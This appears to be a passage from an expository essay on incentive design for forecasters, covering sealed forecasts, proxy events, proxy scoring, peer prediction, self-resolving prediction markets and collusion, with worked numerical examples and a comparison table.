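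The principal also loses the use of the forecasts he seals. If each one would improve a decision by $10,000, sealing 2% of them costs him an average of $200 per report. With a reserve of only $10,000, he would have to seal 10%, which raises the average to $1,000. Irregular rewards are not a problem for an AI system, but it learns only from sealed rounds, so at 2% it needs 50 times as many rounds as it would if every round were sealed.

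### What a sealed forecast describes

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero in sealed rounds but not in published ones. The self-fulfilling forecast for that company was 10.5, but training did not reward the network for giving it.

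A sealed forecast therefore has the same target as Chan's audit, the probability before any announcement, but the principal does not need an auditor who can measure that probability. The forecast misleads readers who take it as a prediction of what will happen next, but it works well as a warning. In the Covid-19 example, where every published forecast was wrong, a sealed forecaster reports that an outbreak is certain, and officials who read the report impose distancing and prevent the outbreak. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions.

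The warning fails if the principal asks someone else whenever he seals a report, a mistake that Armstrong and O'Rourke caution against. Suppose the health officials respond to a sealed report by consulting a second forecaster under the same 2% rule. She reports that an outbreak is certain, and 98% of the time the officials read her report and prevent it. The first forecaster is paid only when his own report is sealed, and in those rounds an outbreak now happens only 2% of the time, so his honest report is 2%. When the officials read that report, they do nothing, and the outbreak follows. They can avoid this by using a single random draw to decide whether to seal all forecasts of the same event.

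The outcome must also become known in sealed rounds. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a forecaster who is asked whether a medical treatment will work. She has a reason to answer well only if doctors try the treatment even when nobody has read her answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version with the sealing only inside the world model that an AI system uses to choose its answer. The principal then loses no forecasts, but he must be able to specify that model, which he cannot do for a human expert.

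### Sabotage in sealed rounds

Sealing a report stops people from reacting to it, but the forecaster can still influence the event directly. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that their system can affect the world only through its answers and that nobody can tamper with the automatic scoring. Neither assumption holds for an engineer who can wreck the project being forecast.

Sealing can make sabotage more attractive if the forecaster can find out whether her report is sealed before she acts. Suppose the project has a 0.3 chance of success and wrecking it costs her $500. Under the ordinary rule, planning to wreck it would raise her expected payment by only $210, so she leaves it alone. The calculation is the same under sealing if she cannot find out which reports are sealed. If she can, she can report 0 every time and wreck the project only in the 2% of rounds that are sealed. She then expects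 $1,000 in payments and $10 in costs, compared with $790 for honesty. The principal loses those projects and receives a useless forecast for the rest. He therefore has to hide the draw from her until the event is over, which is hard if she can see whether her colleagues are acting on her forecast.

A bonus for success removes this incentive. With the repaired quadratic rule, an honest forecaster expects $1,090, while one who reports 0 and wrecks every sealed project expects $1,000 before costs. When forecasts are published, the bonus makes them less accurate. It does not do so here, because the report has no effect on the event in the rounds that pay.

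### Events outside the forecaster's reach

The principal can instead ask about an event that the forecaster cannot influence but that helps predict the one the principal cares about. A company that wants to know whether a product will launch on time could ask the engineer whether a supplier will deliver a component by June. Oesterheld and Conitzer's question about what the client wants was also safe to score because the forecaster could not influence the answer.

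Suppose the launch has a 0.8 chance of being on time if the component arrives and a 0.1 chance if it does not. If the engineer gives the delivery a probability of 0.6, the company can calculate a 0.52 chance of an on-time launch. But if the company has found another supplier, raising the chance without the component to 0.6, the correct figure is 0.72. The engineer may know this, but her payment gives her no reason to mention it.

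She also has less reason to investigate the launch. A study that would move her probability of an on-time launch from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9 might move her probability of delivery only from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6. If the company pays her $1,000 times the quadratic score, the study is worth $10 to her instead of $160. The company would have to multiply the payments by 16 to restore the old incentive.

Larger payments are harmless if she has no influence, but they increase what she can gain from any influence the company has overlooked. If she can move the probability of delivery by at most two percentage points, she can gain at most $20 at the original scale and $320 at the larger one. The designer has to be right about what she cannot do, as with aligned rules that rely on limits on the forecaster's actions. Some of the bettors that Dai and colleagues studied could apparently influence even the price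 of Bitcoin.

The designer can test for influence by choosing at random which forecasters to pay, or how much, and checking whether the event happens more often in one group. With 800 cases in each group and an event that happens about half the time, chance alone typically produces a difference of 2.5 percentage points, so the designer could barely detect an influence of five points and would miss one of two points. It is safer to ask about something already settled that the forecaster does not yet know, such as the result of a test that an outside laboratory has finished but not released. The forecaster may still be able to tamper with the record, so someone else should keep it.

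The payment can also be based on an estimate of the probability being forecast. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) use a quadratic version that pays 1 − (r − z)², where r is the forecaster's report and z is the estimate. They prove that this rule is strictly proper exactly when z equals the true probability on average. Random errors in z lower the forecaster's average payment but don't change her best report. A consistent error does change it. For example, if an outside auditor's estimates run ten percentage points too high, she does best to report ten points more than she believes.

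### Other people's reports

An estimate can come from other forecasters. In *peer prediction*, the principal pays each person according to how well her report predicts what someone else reports. In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen (2013) define this family of mechanisms as those in which payments depend on the reports and not on the true state of the world.

By the formula, a saboteur who changes the event after all the reports are in therefore cannot change her payment. Neither paper offers its method as a defence against people who change the outcome. Peer prediction is for questions whose answers nobody can check, and Witkowski and colleagues wanted to score forecasts without waiting for the events.

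Paying for agreement seriously distorts reports when there are few forecasters. Witkowski and colleagues describe a coin that is equally likely to land heads 80% or 20% of the time. Two people each flip it once in private and then forecast the next flip. Someone who sees heads believes the chance of heads is 0.68. But the other person may have seen tails and would then honestly report 0.32, so she expects an honest report of 0.565 on average. If the quadratic proxy rule pays her for matching the other person's report, she reports 0.565. The other person reasons the same way, and each keeps moving toward the middle in response to the other until both report 0.5. Waggoner and Chen prove more generally that paying for agreement elicits only what everyone already knows in common.

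A large group can do better. Witkowski and colleagues averaged many forecasts and moved the average closer to 0 or 1 (from 0.7 to 0.84, for example) to allow for the different information each forecaster has. They tested this estimate on 98 geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. With 30 questions, scores based on the estimate identified the better of two forecasters about 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. The test only covered how well the scores measure accuracy when nobody is trying to earn money from the estimate. A principal who uses the estimate for payment should leave out a forecaster's own report when scoring that forecaster.

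### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies the idea to a market. Traders arrive one at a time, and each changes the forecast once. After every trade, the market has a small chance of closing. The last k traders receive a flat fee, and everyone else receives the logarithmic market score, calculated with the final forecast in place of the outcome. Equivalently, a share in success pays 0.7 if the final forecast is 0.7. Srinivasan and colleagues designed the market mainly for outcomes that nobody can verify, but note that it also works for others. They do not claim that it prevents manipulation of the outcome.

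The flat fees guard against a trader misleading the person whose forecast settles her bet. In an example from the paper, a trader's information could put the event's probability at either 0.49 or 0.99, and the next trader knows almost nothing. If the probability is 0.49, she scores −0.693 by reporting it honestly, but −0.055 by reporting 0.99, because the next trader believes her. Her influence fades as more people with information of their own trade after her. Under the paper's bound, 45 later traders are enough to limit her average effect on the final forecast to at most one percentage point if everyone's information is right 70% of the time, and 11 are enough if it is right 90% of the time. Honest reporting can be optimal with fewer later traders than the bound requires.

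The guarantee assumes that traders start from the same beliefs and that their information is independent given the outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) concludes that the market cannot be truthful without shared starting beliefs, which the optimists and pessimists in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model do not have. There is also little practical evidence. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes markets on whether scientific studies would replicate, which the organisers settled on the closing prices because the replications took too long. The markets were right 75% of the time, but the traders had expected to be paid on real results. The review finds no other reason to think that an ordinary market settled on its own price would work, since its shares have no value of their own.

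Protection against sabotage depends on what later traders know. The saboteur in the earlier example made 299 in a logarithmic market with b = 100 by raising the price of failure from 0.05 to 0.99 and then wrecking the project. In a market that settles itself, she loses 418 if later traders return the price to 0.05, even if the project then fails. But if they hear about the wreck before the market closes, the final price of failure stays at 0.99 and she makes 291. Traders who follow the project closely therefore improve the forecast but weaken the protection. Collecting all reports at once, before anyone can see the effects of an action, would protect the project, but it would bring back the problem of the two coin flippers.

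### Collusion

Forecasters can profit without sabotaging anything if they agree on what to report. Suppose a market that settles itself opens at 0.5 with b = 100, and the traders agree that the first will report 0.99 and the rest will repeat it. The first earns 64, close to the most the market can pay in scores, and can share it with the others. This plan doesn't harm the project, but it makes the forecast worthless. Srinivasan and colleagues note that if all traders make the same report, everyone after the first scores zero. That makes the plan unattractive only if the traders cannot share the money.

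The random closing makes it harder to bribe the person who sets the final price, because nobody knows in advance who that will be. Every bet settles on the same final forecast. If each bet instead settled on the forecast made a fixed, even number of trades later, colluding traders could alternate between 0 and 1 and claim unlimited payments without learning anything.

Some collusion cannot always be penalised. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, consider people who agree to swap the names of the answers, so that everyone says "success" when they mean "failure" and vice versa. They prove that, for any useful mechanism that doesn't verify answers, there are settings in which such a group earns at least as much as honest people do. They also designed a mechanism under which other shared strategies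 pay less than honesty. They consider the swap unnatural because it takes extreme coordination, but a project team of ten who see each other regularly could coordinate more easily.

The principal can defend himself by choosing the last k traders, as Srinivasan and colleagues suggest, from people he trusts. But if he has k well-informed people with no connection to the project, he could ask them for the forecast directly.

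### Comparing the three methods

| | Sealed reports | An event outside her reach | Other people's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence that no longer pays | Changing the event by announcing a forecast, or by steering a decision | Any action on the event the principal cares about | Changing the event after the reports are in, or without the others finding out |
| Influence that can still pay | Direct sabotage | Acting on the substitute event or its measurement | Anything the others learn of before they report, and collusion |
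| Information lost | The forecasts he seals, and what will happen after people read a forecast | Whatever she knows that has no bearing on the substitute event | Whatever the others will not learn before they report |
| Money needed | The same on average, but 50 times the largest payment if he seals 2% | 16 times the payments in the engineer's case | In a market that settles itself, an ordinary market's budget plus k flat fees |

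The flat fees can be the largest part of the budget. To score 20 traders on average when k is 45, the principal needs about 65 traders, and paying 45 of them a flat fee of $20 each costs $900. In a logarithmic market with b = $100 that opens at 0.5, the scores of the other traders cost the principal at most about $69 in total.
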